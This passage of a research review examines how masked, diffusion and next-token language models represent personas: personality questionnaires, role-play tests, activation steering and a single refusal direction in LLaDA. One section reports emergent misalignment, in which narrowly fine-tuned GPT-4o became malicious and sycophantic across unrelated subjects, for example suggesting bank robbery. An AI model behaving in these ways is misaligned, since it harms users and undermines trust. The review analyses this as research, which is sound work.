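The best-known measurements of next-token models test whether they can state an author's traits. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave models a Reddit user's public comments and asked them to play an expert investigator, reason step by step about the content and language, and give their three best guesses for each attribute. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the test covered 520 profiles hand-labelled for eight attributes, including age, occupation, birthplace and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time.

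This figure isn't comparable with the F1 scores in *SocioProbe*. GPT-4 read a collection of comments by each person, which might mention a commute or a school reunion, while the probes on the masked models used single posts or reviews. GPT-4 was also far larger and had gone through post-training. It could have reached many of its answers by reasoning from stated facts, without modeling the writer's voice.

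A follow-up from October 2026, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, makes the test harder by choosing texts whose style goes against the stereotype for the writer's age. In most natural text, formality correlates with age, so a model can score well by guessing age from formality. In this case study, six frontier models misjudged ages, their confidence didn't reliably indicate whether they were right, and explaining their answers didn't lead them to correct the mistakes. Asking a model to state a trait is therefore an unreliable measure of what it has inferred about the writer, even for the strongest next-token models. Its answer may reflect a stereotype about how older people write and little about the particular person.

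The same paper describes an audit by Wyss and Overdorf (2025) that comes closer to testing whether a model uses an author's traits. They had a classifier match social-media posts to candidate authors, then removed the true author from the list. The classifier tended to choose someone from the true author's demographic group, so group traits seem to have influenced its choice. But this audit also tested choosing between authors, not predicting what someone would write.

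BERT can't do a guessing task like Staab's because it has no procedure for writing a long answer. Researchers could have it fill the gap in "The person who wrote this is a ___", but it might fail only because such sentences are rare in its training text. So it matters less whether a masked model can state an author's trait than whether the trait affects the model's ordinary predictions.

### No results yet for diffusion models

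No one appears to have published a test of whether a diffusion model can infer anything about a human author. Researchers could run the Reddit test on diffusion models without changing it, since these models can answer questions. They could also probe LLaDA, because its weights are open.

Two papers on related topics do not fill this gap. *Every Step Counts* (2025) identifies which diffusion model generated a text, not which person wrote it. It records how a diffusion model fills in a text step by step, builds a statistical profile of each model from these records, and assigns a new text to the model whose profile fits best. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) concerns privacy, as Staab's work does, but such attacks try to establish whether a particular text was in the training data, and a model could have memorised a diary without representing anything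 about the person who kept it.

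## Can these models answer as a described person or play a character?

Role-play is harder for a masked model than author inference because the model has to produce text as well as interpret it. But BERT can do a limited version. Given a description of a person and a sentence with one word missing, it can choose a word that suits that person. Researchers can combine its choices across a questionnaire into a personality score.

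Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, used this idea to compare a masked model with a next-token model. They gave the same questionnaire to the smaller BERT and the smallest GPT-2, without further training. Both models are tiny by current standards, so this is early evidence about small models.

### A personality test with blanks

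The questionnaire has 50 items and measures the "Big Five" traits: extroversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. People normally rate how much they agree with statements such as "I am the life of the party". Caron and Srivastava changed this item to "I am ___ the life of the party" and had the model fill the blank with "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always", scored from 1 to 5.

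BERT's answer was whichever of the five words it gave the highest probability in the blank. GPT-2 can't use the words after a blank, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the five complete sentences. For the item "I ___ start conversations", with invented numbers, GPT-2's calculation might look like this:

| Word | Probability after "I" | Probability that "start conversations" follows | Product | Share of the five |
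|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0.020 | 0.00010 | 0.0000020 | 25% |
| rarely | 0.001 | 0.00060 | 0.0000006 | 7% |
| sometimes | 0.004 | 0.00030 | 0.0000012 | 15% |
| often | 0.005 | 0.00050 | 0.0000025 | 31% |
| always | 0.012 | 0.00015 | 0.0000018 | 22% |

"Never" is the most likely word after "I", but "often" is the most likely given the whole sentence, so GPT-2 gets 4 points. BERT reads both sides of the blank and gives all five probabilities in one step. If BERT had learned the same facts about English as GPT-2, its probabilities would have the same ratios as those in the last column, and it would also answer "often". As in the pronoun test on the Ettin models, the two methods agree in principle, but two imperfect networks can make different errors.

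Only the top word counts, so the scores are coarse. Suppose the researchers put "I am never the life of the party" before this item, and the share of "never" rises from 25% to 33% while "often" falls to 23%. The score drops from 4 points to 1. If a different sentence raised "often" from 31% to 90%, the score wouldn't change.

Each trait has ten items, and its score runs from 0 to 40. For extroversion, the formula is

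extroversion = 20 + points on five items like "I start conversations" − points on five items like "I don't talk a lot"

When given no description, both models scored within 26 percentile points of the human median on every trait. Caron and Srivastava think this suggests that the training text reflected the population's personalities to some extent. But a score near the median is poor evidence of a human-like personality, because a model that answered "always" to every extroversion item would score 20 + 25 − 25 = 20, exactly the human median, and so would a model that always answered "never".

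### One sentence of context

The researchers then put one completed item before each question. Combining ten items with five adverbs gave 50 contexts for each trait. They rated each context from −2 to 2 by how much it should lower or raise the trait. For extroversion, "I am always the life of the party" is rated 2 and "I always don't talk a lot" is rated −2.

The correlation between these ratings and the changes in score was 0.40 for BERT and 0.54 for GPT-2, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average changes were:

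| Rating of the context | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3.4 | −7.3 |
| −1 | −3.2 | −4.6 |
| 0 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| 1 | +2.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | +4.0 | +1.6 |

Between the lowest and highest ratings, BERT's score rose by 7.3 points on average and GPT-2's by 8.9. So context changed BERT's score almost as much as GPT-2's, but less reliably, since BERT's changes varied more at every rating.

The paper's headline figures are much higher and put BERT slightly ahead, at 0.84 to GPT-2's 0.81. These are medians of correlations calculated separately for each context item, across its five adverbs. The means of the same correlations were only 0.40 for BERT and 0.54 for GPT-2. Both models thus followed most of the items closely but moved the wrong way on a minority.

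The questionnaire also included the item that served as context, so a model could score higher by repeating the adverb it had just read. When the researchers replaced the answer to that item with the model's usual answer, the mean correlations fell to 0.25 for BERT and 0.40 for GPT-2. They warn that the adjusted and original figures aren't directly comparable, because fewer answers can change in the adjusted scores.

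The published version, *Manipulating the Perceived Personality Traits of Language Models* (2023), adds a check that uses the test's original answers in sentences like "I ___ that I am the life of the party". It reports mean correlations of 0.22 and 0.29 for two of BERT's traits, and between 0.10 and 0.61 for four of GPT-2's. Caron and Srivastava call these similar trends, but they give no figures for BERT's other three traits, so it's hard to tell how much BERT's result depends on the wording.

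### Word association as a rival explanation

A model might repeat the adverb from the context in every blank, and the researchers' correction removes only one of the ten answers. The scoring rules let us work out how such a model would do:

| Trait | Items that add points | Items that subtract points | Score if every answer is "never" | Score if every answer is "always" | BERT without context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
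| Extroversion | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Agreeableness | 6 | 4 | 16 | 24 | 27 |
| Conscientiousness | 6 | 4 | 16 | 24 | 25 |
| Emotional stability | 2 | 8 | 32 | 8 | 22 |
| Openness | 7 | 3 | 12 | 28 | 25 |

Repeating "never" lowers agreeableness, which is right after "I never have a soft heart" but wrong after "I never insult people". Over all 50 context items, a model that only repeated adverbs would get a mean correlation of 0.28, or 0.08 after the researchers' correction, if we count extroversion as zero because its score never changes. BERT's uncorrected 0.40 is therefore less impressive than it looks, but its corrected 0.25 is well above the 0.08 from repetition, and GPT-2's 0.40 is further above it.

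The contexts with the largest effects also show that BERT did more than repeat. "I am never the life of the party" lowered its extroversion score, although repetition would have raised it from 18 to 20. "I am always prepared" raised its conscientiousness score, although repetition would have lowered it from 25 to 24. But for the other eight combinations of trait and model, the strongest context moved the score in the same direction as repetition would have.

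Caron and Srivastava suggest that double negatives caused some of the wrong-way changes, in contexts such as "I never don't like to draw attention to myself". A reader who pictured the speaker would work out, with some effort, that this person likes attention, but a network that merely associated "never" with "attention" would treat the speaker as disliking it. Repetition is another possible cause. It would also reverse plain sentences like "I never insult people", so comparing those with the double negatives would help separate the two causes.

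Even a model that handled negatives perfectly might not represent a person. People who write about being the life of the party also tend to write about starting conversations, and a network can learn that the two phrases go together without representing a sociable speaker. In the two-author example, too, a correlation between spellings led to the same predictions as a model of the author.

Caron and Srivastava used 1,119 Reddit comments as contexts, mostly from people describing their own personalities, and looked for phrases associated with changes in score. Many of the associations made sense. For example, "friendly" was associated with higher extroversion in BERT, and "don't like people" with lower. But pieces of the question "will you go out with me" were associated with higher emotional stability, which seems more like a chance association with the words than a judgement about the writer.

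The same comments brought the two models closer together. Without context, their scores differed by 3 or 4 points on every trait. If we add the average change to each starting score, the differences shrink to between 0 and 2.5 points. For conscientiousness, BERT rises from 25 to 28.8 and GPT-2 falls from 29 to 28.7. This suggests that some of the difference between the models' default "personalities" disappears when both are given the same person's words, although this is a comparison of averages and any first-person text might have a similar effect.

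### Descriptions written by real people

The researchers also paid people online to take the questionnaire and describe their personalities in 75 to 150 words. They kept 404 responses. Each model then answered the questionnaire with a person's description as context, and the researchers compared its scores with that person's.

With outliers excluded, the correlations reached 0.44 for BERT and 0.48 for GPT-2, so the models' scores accounted for about 19% and 23% of the variation in people's scores. GPT-2's lead ranged from 0.01 to 0.08, depending on how the responses were filtered. If each figure combines all five traits, it may be somewhat inflated, because people in general score higher on agreeableness than on extroversion, and BERT does too even without reading a description. But the correlations were positive for each trait separately in both models.

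This is closer to role-play than the single-sentence test, since a self-description may mention a job, a wife and a weekly barbecue. Word association is still a serious alternative explanation. For example, one participant wrote about being "quiet and reserved", and the questionnaire has an item about being quiet around strangers. The study has no simple baseline, such as a count of words like "shy" and "anxious", so we can't tell how much either network added.

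The 2022 version also includes a test in which the only description was a name. It replaced the first-person items with sentences such as "David ___ has excellent ideas", using 20 common male and 20 common female names. BERT's average conscientiousness was at the 49th percentile for male names and the 68th for female names. Both models also gave female names higher emotional stability, whereas studies of people tend to find the reverse. Caron and Srivastava say the samples are too small for firm conclusions, but the results suggest that a model can change its answers to suit a described person and still be wrong about such people.

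### An error about GPT-2's training data

Radford, Wu and colleagues, who built GPT-2, report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) that it learned from about 8 million web pages. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describes the same data. Both versions of the study instead claim that GPT-2, like BERT, learned from BooksCorpus, a collection of 800 million words from books. The comparison would be much fairer if that were true.

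Every item in the questionnaire is about "I", and GPT-2's training data probably included much more writing by ordinary people about themselves than BERT's did. That difference could easily explain GPT-2's lead of a few hundredths, so we shouldn't credit the lead to next-token prediction. BERT's score is perhaps more informative, because it shows that a model with no next-token training and very little personal writing in its data can still match its answers to a description to some extent.

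Larger next-token models don't do this perfectly either. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) told several chat models to answer a 44-item Big Five questionnaire as someone high or low in a given trait. None was consistent across all the traits. Claude 3 Haiku did well on openness and conscientiousness, while GPT-4o separated high from low agreeableness well. These models are now old, but they were far larger than BERT and had been post-trained, so uneven control over traits isn't unique to masked models.

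A good questionnaire score may not carry over to behaviour either. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) gave questionnaires on personality and self-control to six base models and their post-trained versions, and reports a gap between what the models said about themselves and what they did. BERT has hardly any behaviour to compare with its answers. Caron and Srivastava had GPT-2 continue openings such as "I never have excellent ideas. Others say that I ...", which it completed with "am a fool". They then gave GPT-2 the questionnaire again with each continuation as the new context, so the same model both wrote and assessed the text. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.49 with those from the original context. They left BERT out because they considered it "not well suited for text generation".

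### Survey answers from a news diet

Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, used BERT to predict the opinions of groups. They trained copies of it further, each on one week of coronavirus news from a single outlet: CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or National Public Radio. Each copy then filled blanks in survey questions that the researchers had rewritten as statements. In "The coronavirus outbreak is a ___ threat", for instance, the choices were "major" and "minor". The score for an answer was

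score = P(answer or a synonym, after training on the news) / P(answer, before that training)

The researchers compared these scores with surveys of more than 12,000 Americans from March to June 2020, using the share of each outlet's audience that had chosen each answer. Across the 256 comparisons (32 questions, two answers each, for four outlets), the correlation was 0.458.

Unlike Caron and Srivastava, Chu and colleagues included simple baselines. The correlation was 0.274 for BERT without the news training and 0.237 for a model that only counted three-word sequences in the same news. So BERT used more than stock phrases from the articles. But it was sensitive to word choice, and the correlation fell to 0.190 without the synonyms.

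It's less clear that the trained copies represented different kinds of people. The correlation combines all the questions and outlets, so part of it could come from predicting the answers that most Americans gave that spring, whatever they watched. The outlets did make a difference in at least one case, where the Fox copy favoured "minor threat" more than the CNN copy did. When the researchers looked for the sentences in each outlet's coverage closest to that answer, more of Fox's played down the danger.

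This suggests that BERT may have learned what each outlet said instead of what its audience was like. A second study, on consumer confidence, suggests the same. The correlation was only 0.104 across all questions. It was 0.376 for questions about how the country had been doing, but negative for questions about how people's own circumstances had changed. A reporter's account of the economy helps answer the first kind of question but is little help in predicting whether a particular viewer can now afford to retire. A model of the viewer might have helped with both kinds.

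The study includes no next-token model for comparison, so it can't show whether BERT's training objective helped or hindered it. The study also changed BERT's persona by training it, while in role-play a model has to take the persona from a description.

### From one gap to a whole scene

In all of these tests, BERT adds a single word to a sentence someone else wrote. To play a character in a scene, a model has to decide what to say, remember what has already happened and react to other people. *PersonaArena* (2026) describes such a test. It has a bank of 1,000 profiles with occupations, personality traits and life experiences, and each run places ten of them in realistic scenes. The model under test plays the main character, and a fixed model, Qwen3-32B, plays everyone else. Three models, including Qwen3-32B, judge the performance, and a fourth settles large disagreements.

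BERT could attempt a scene only by a makeshift method, such as filling in a row of blanks after the description one by one. But if the description and the reply each took up 200 tokens, half of the text would be missing at the start, and BERT was trained with only 15% missing. The description, the scene and the dialogue would also have to fit into 512 tokens. The three-blank procedure that Weller and colleagues used for the Ettin encoders avoids starting with so much text missing, but they didn't use it to have the encoders play characters.

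A masked model's failure to sustain a scene would therefore fit janus's point that BERT can't carry a scene forward, but it would be weak evidence that the model lacked a representation of the character. The same network could produce the questionnaire results and still fail at role-play. It might predict roughly what a shy person would say in one gap but be unable to write that person's next five sentences.

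Fluent writing isn't enough to show that a model can role-play, either. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a case in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained next-token model, was given a full profile of a character called Selene and the dialogue so far. Its reply was fluent and suited the scene but made little use of the profile. The paper attributes this to training that didn't explicitly reward the model for drawing on a role profile. This is one example from a paper that proposes a remedy, so it may not be typical, but it is a reason not to assume that next-token prediction fully teaches a model to role-play.

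A model may choose an action that fits a character but that it would have chosen without the persona. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stop books and scripts partway through and let models continue as the characters. At each decision, they compare the character's action with what the same model does without the persona. In three out of four decisions, the model's default action was already one the persona would accept. When the default didn't fit the persona, it was more cautious than the character would have been. A test without this control could count a model's default caution as successful portrayal of a cautious character. Caron and Srivastava's study includes a version of this control, since it measures how much context changes each model's score.

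### Style and role-play in diffusion models

Diffusion chat models don't struggle to write text as BERT does, so researchers could give them the same role-play tests they give other chatbots. A short search of research papers found no role-play or personality test of a diffusion chat model, although developers or users may have published one elsewhere.

The closest comparison is about style. Tarım and Onan (2025), in *Can You Detect the Difference?*, took the abstracts of 500 scientific papers and had LLaDA 8B and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rephrase them. They also had both models write new abstracts from the titles alone. They measured how predictable each text was to GPT-2, where a higher perplexity means a less predictable text, and how much its sentences varied in length:

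| Measure | Human originals | LLaMA | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, rephrased abstracts | 43.0 | 18.4 | 44.6 |
| Perplexity, abstracts from titles | 43.0 | 25.3 | 17.3 |
| Variation in sentence length, rephrased | 0.334 | 0.244 | 0.251 |
| Variation in sentence length, from titles | 0.334 | 0.307 | 0.184 |

Tarım and Onan conclude that diffusion text closely mimics human text on both measures, but their figures support this only for the perplexity of the rephrased abstracts. LLaDA's versions also shared much more wording with the originals than LLaMA's did, so they may have looked human partly because they kept so many human-written words. When the models were given only a title, LLaDA's text was more predictable than LLaMA's and its sentences were more uniform. They describe this uniformity as closer to human writing, but LLaMA's score of 0.307 is much closer to the human score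 of 0.334 than LLaDA's 0.184 is.

The models differed in their training text as well as their objective, so the comparison couldn't have isolated the effect of diffusion even if all the results had agreed. LLaDA also generated text in blocks of 32 tokens from left to right. Its perplexity was well above LLaMA's on one task and well below it on another, so neither figure reflects a fixed diffusion style.

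The larger problem for personas is that the study measured the models' default style on very impersonal text, without assigning them a character. To learn about role-play, a researcher could have LLaDA write the same abstract as a cautious statistician and as an excitable inventor, then check whether readers can tell which is which. The two versions should also differ in what they claim. *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters* (2024) similarly divides role-play into a character's style and knowledge. It tests whether a model keeps a consistent identity through a dialogue and gets facts about the role right. For example, a model playing a medieval monk might write convincing old-fashioned English but fail on knowledge by recommending a website.

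Some work uses diffusion models to simulate things other than people. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) uses them to simulate the environments in which AI agents train, such as a web search tool that returns results or an error message. The model's instructions include the state of the environment, the rules of the domain and directions for steering what happens. If a diffusion model can keep to such a description, it can presumably keep to some descriptions of people, although a search tool has no temperament or beliefs to keep consistent.

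Dream would be convenient to test first because it shares a Qwen base model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the Selene example. But Dream started from that base model's weights, so a good performance would show only that role-play can survive diffusion training. LLaDA would be a better test of whether diffusion training can produce role-play. A researcher could use LLaDA as the main character in *PersonaArena* without changing the procedure, though it would be wise to add human judges. The benchmark's judges are next-token models, which might penalize a diffusion model for an odd sentence in an otherwise sound portrayal, or reward it for fluent text that shows little of the character.

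## Can a trait be steered from inside, and does narrow training shift the whole persona?

A model can seem to play a character by echoing words from the character's description, which made the questionnaire results for BERT and GPT-2 hard to interpret. Activation steering avoids this problem because it changes only the numbers inside the network and leaves the text the same. If adding the same numbers makes a model ruder on every subject, the network probably contains something that controls rudeness in general.

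### How researchers compute a trait direction

Chen and colleagues developed a widely used recipe for next-token models and called the results persona vectors. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) follows the same recipe and lays out the steps. Researchers write one instruction that brings out a trait and another that holds it back, and the model answers under each. They record the activations at one layer and average them over the tokens of the replies. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

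v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

When the model writes a new reply, they add the vector at every token:

new activation = old activation + α · v

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes away from the trait. Real layers have thousands of numbers per token, but suppose one had only two, with averages of (3, 1) for rude replies and (1, 2) for polite ones. Subtracting the polite average from the rude one gives the vector (2, −1), and with α = 0.5 an activation of (1, 1) would become (2, 0.5). If both sets of replies answer the same questions, the subtraction mostly removes the subject matter.

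*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reuses five of Chen's traits: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, apathetic and humorous. Hallucinating, or making up facts, isn't a personality trait in the everyday sense, so "persona" in this work means any consistent way of behaving.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, measured the effect of a single direction in a model's activations. They had Gemma-3-27B, a post-trained next-token model, choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, then fitted a score to each task that explained the choices. They trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the activations and used the probe's weights as the direction, instead of a difference of averages.

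To steer the model's choice between two tasks, they added the direction to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. With a push of 6% of the typical activation size, the model chose the favoured task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when the push was reversed. A random direction of the same size had no effect, so the result didn't come from just disturbing the network.

The direction also worked when a prompt gave the model another persona. Across six personas, the same range of steering strengths moved the choice rate from about 5% to about 95%. An "evil" persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, yet the probe trained on the Assistant predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. This correlation is weak, but a probe that captured only the Assistant's preferences should have produced a negative one. The personas therefore seem to share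 part of the mechanism behind their preferences.

In open-ended conversation, the same steering made the evil persona more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the Assistant was. The effect of steering along a direction thus depends on the persona the model is already expressing. A diffusion model and a next-token model with different default personas might therefore respond differently to steering even if they represented traits in the same way.

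### Where and when to steer a diffusion model

In a model with causal attention, only positions at or after the end of a request can reflect the whole request, so researchers usually take steering directions from those positions. LLaDA has bidirectional attention, so even a formatting token before the request can reflect what the user asked. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that these early positions were about as useful as later ones for the behaviour they studied.

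The timing of steering also matters, because a direction computed from finished text may not suit a reply that is still mostly blank. *DLM-Scope* (2026) adds its directions at every step, either at all positions or only at those the model is updating. *TRACESTEER* (2026), which aims to reduce false statements, computes a new direction at each step from the current activations and the model's previous draft of the reply.

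In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) measured when a text's topic, sentiment and formality form in four diffusion models: LLaDA, Dream, and the smaller MDLM and SEDD, which have 124 million parameters each. For each model, they trained sparse autoencoders, which split the activations into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. They then tracked the features linked to each attribute.

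In MDLM, topic features reached half of their growth 2% of the way through generation, while sentiment features reached half at 23%. In Dream, all of the growth came in the last quarter. Zhou and colleagues think this is probably because Dream started as a next-token model. That is possible, but Dream also uses its own sampler, which could affect the timing.

The researchers then steered each attribute hardest at the steps where it normally forms. The table compares this method with the difference of averages and with a plain instruction in the prompt. Each percentage is a classifier's average confidence that the text had the intended attribute, and the number in brackets is a language model's fluency rating from 1 to 5.

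| Model | No steering | Difference of averages | Sparse features, timed | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 35.1% (3.56) | 52.8% (3.41) | 84.8% (2.97) | 63.6% (3.15) |
| Dream 7B | 30.8% (3.75) | 95.5% (2.96) | 98.8% (2.21) | 54.1% (3.57) |
| SEDD | 33.4% (2.23) | 97.1% (2.12) | 89.1% (2.17) | – |
| MDLM | 34.2% (2.32) | 69.9% (1.34) | 89.1% (2.15) | – |

Researchers can therefore steer all four models, although only Dream had any next-token training. The difference of averages worked far better on Dream than on LLaDA. Dream may have inherited its steerability from Qwen, but SEDD responded just as well without any such inheritance. LLaDA also responded strongly once the researchers used sparse features, so it evidently had usable directions that the simpler method missed. Someone who had tried only the simpler method on LLaDA and Dream could easily have blamed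 diffusion training for LLaDA's weaker response.

Zhou and colleagues also compared MDLM with SEDD, which has the same architecture and training data but a different diffusion loss. At the layer they examined, SEDD's features carried 2.1 times as much signal about sentiment and 3.4 times as much about formality, but slightly less about topic. This suggests that the loss can affect how a network represents style even when the training data is the same. But two runs with the same loss can also differ, so repeat runs are needed to tell how much of the gap comes from the loss.

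Topic, sentiment and formality are properties of a text, and someone's personality is more than that. *ILRR* (2026) comes a little closer by testing whether pulling the activations of MDLM and LLaDA towards those of a reference text can steer them towards toxic text. But one insulting passage doesn't show a consistently hostile character, and none of these studies tests whether a steered diffusion model keeps a trait such as hostility or sycophancy across many subjects, which is what persona vectors are supposed to achieve.

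The sampler can also change a diffusion model's tone, through its choice of which guesses to keep at each step. Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026), in *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*, ranked the guesses by

λ · (the network's confidence) + (1 − λ) · (the guess's contribution to the target)

To measure how much a guessed word contributed to, say, negative sentiment, they deleted it from the draft and checked how far a classifier's score fell. As they lowered λ, LLaDA's text moved further towards the target and became less fluent, and Dream behaved similarly. The network and any activation steering stayed the same, so the sampler alone caused the shift. Comparisons of how well two diffusion models respond to a trait direction should therefore use the same sampler.

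### Refusal in LLaDA

Shnaidman and colleagues studied the refusal of harmful requests, a behaviour that belongs more clearly to a chatbot's character. They found that refusal in LLaDA models depends largely on a single direction, which has most of its effect in the early refinement steps. The direction works in both English and Chinese, so it isn't tied to particular English phrases. Arditi and colleagues (2024) had found a similar direction in next-token models. Evidently, a broad behaviour can also depend largely on one direction in a model with no next-token pretraining.

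The refusal result is weak evidence about the personas that a model learns in pretraining. A base model has little reason to refuse anything, and LLaDA learned to refuse in post-training, from examples that next-token chatbots may have partly written. On the persona selection model, post-training would have picked out a cautious character that the network could already simulate. But the result would also fit if post-training had tied dangerous subjects to a stock reply, without the network representing a cautious person at all.

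The researchers also tried LLaDA's refusal direction in Llama 3 8B, a next-token model, where it had no measurable effect. They conclude that the way a network represents safety depends on its architecture. That may be true, but this test can't show it, because the two networks were trained separately and the hundredth number in a LLaDA activation has no particular relation to the hundredth number in a Llama activation. A direction copied between two separately trained next-token models might fail for the same reason, and the researchers don't report that comparison.

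### Different vectors with the same effect

Even within one model, a trait may not have a unique direction. Suppose an activation has three numbers and the later layers ignore the third. The vectors (2, −1, 0) and (2, −1, 5) would then steer the model identically, although they point in quite different directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this. For a small push,

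change in output ≈ α · J · v

where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. If J · u = 0 for some direction u, then v + u has the same effect as v. Large networks tend to have many directions that make little or no difference to the output, so many different vectors can produce the same behaviour. The proof relies on the approximation above and doesn't cover strong pushes.

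They tested the idea on two next-token models and five traits, including politeness and agreeableness. Adding a random direction at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they consider negligible. They also computed each steering vector by two methods. The cosine between the two versions (1 means the same direction, −1 means opposite directions) ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

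The comparison of methods is less convincing than the proof. Two vectors that point in partly opposite directions would also have similar effects if both had little effect. One of the methods finds the line along which activations vary most, and which direction along that line counts as positive is arbitrary, so the negative cosines may mean little.

If the argument is right, researchers have to compare a diffusion model with a next-token model by what their trait vectors do, not by whether the vectors look alike. They can measure how far each vector moves the trait, how much fluency the model loses, and whether a random vector of the same size works as well. Even a vector that steers perfectly may not be the one the network uses when it expresses the trait unprompted. Evidence that the network does use it would be stronger if activations also moved along that direction when the model's character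 changed for a reason other than steering.

### When narrow training changes broad behaviour

Betley and colleagues (2025) found a change of this kind by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. According to the persona selection model, this happens because each insecure answer is evidence that the Assistant is malicious, and a malicious Assistant would behave badly on other subjects too.

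*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 requests in each. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Wrong advice also misaligned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the cause can't simply be that the model forgot its safety training.

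The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, when a grader rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers. This kind of training scores the model's own whole answer instead of its predictions of someone else's text. Narrow training can therefore cause the effect without next-token prediction on bad examples. But all of these models had gone through next-token pretraining, and the personas may have come from that stage.

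Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o by training a sparse autoencoder on its activations. They used activations for pretraining text because they expected the important representations to form in pretraining. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the narrow training and tested the 1,000 whose activation had increased the most. Ten of these influenced misalignment especially strongly, and the researchers named the most effective one the "toxic persona" feature. Raising it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it made the misaligned models behave better.

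This is stronger evidence than steering alone because the feature's activation had already risen during training, before anyone steered with it. The feature was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models. However, several features had similar effects, and "toxic persona" is the researchers' interpretation of the texts that activate one of them.

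### Does the whole persona change?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that narrow training doesn't shift the whole persona. They measured how far each test question was from the narrow training data in the original model's activations. Across twelve combinations of model and data set, the further a question was from the training data, the less evil the answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73. Distance made no such difference when they simply told a model to be evil. Rewriting the training data in another format, for example by turning bad medical advice into code that returned the same advice, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

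These results are evidence against the idea that the model switches entirely to an evil character, since such a character should behave badly everywhere. They are weaker evidence against the persona selection model, which allows the Assistant to vary by context. A model could have learned that its Assistant is malicious when someone asks for advice, but be less certain about other situations.

Li and colleagues also question whether a single direction underlies all emergent misalignment. In one model, the directions from training on medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. The low cosine is weak evidence by itself, since different vectors can have the same effect. Stronger evidence comes from a second test, in which removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its misalignment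 worse, whereas removing the medical-advice direction reduced it.

Researchers also disagree about how easily the change reverses. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples, as we might expect if training had only switched between two ready-made characters. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an even faster recovery in a Qwen model, after just 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They still reproduced emergent misalignment, and they tested only one base model, so their result casts more doubt on the quick recovery than on the original effect.

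In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a more regular pattern. They trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field and measured how often the models did so in other fields. After a standard rescaling of the percentages, the rates inside and outside the trained field had nearly the same straight-line relationship in every model. A line fitted to four models explained a median of 67% of the variation in the fifth for unsafe answers and 94% for sycophancy.

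One of the five, Falcon Mamba, has no attention mechanism, so attention doesn't seem to be necessary for bad behaviour to spread. But it is still a next-token model that reads from left to right. Unsafe behaviour also spread less when the researchers trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three, so a comparison between objectives would have to train the same layers in both models.

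There is some evidence that pretraining helps determine where the misalignment spreads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on particular questions before narrow training to predict how well it would behave on those questions afterwards. This worked whether the activations came from the pretrained model or the post-trained version. The activations also reflect a question's subject and format, so they could predict behavior without representing a character.

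A brief search found no tests of emergent misalignment in diffusion models, and none have turned up for masked or encoder-decoder models either. LLaDA would be a good first model to test because it had no next-token pretraining. If training on bad medical advice led it to recommend bank robbery too, next-token pretraining couldn't be necessary for the effect. That result still wouldn't show whether LLaDA's Assistant was partly copied from next-token chatbots.

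## What experiment would separate the objective from the data?

Most existing models differ in several ways, and even the Ettin pairs, which share their training text, differ in both objective and attention. A better experiment would train models from scratch and change one thing at a time. It could combine four training methods with two versions of the same text, making eight kinds of model.

### Four ways to predict the same text

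| Training method | What the model predicts | Attention | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | The next token | Causal | – |
| Right to left | The previous token | Causal | Direction |
| Any order | A token at any position, in random order | Causal | Random orders instead of one fixed order |
| Masked diffusion | Hidden tokens, at every masking rate | Bidirectional | Attention |

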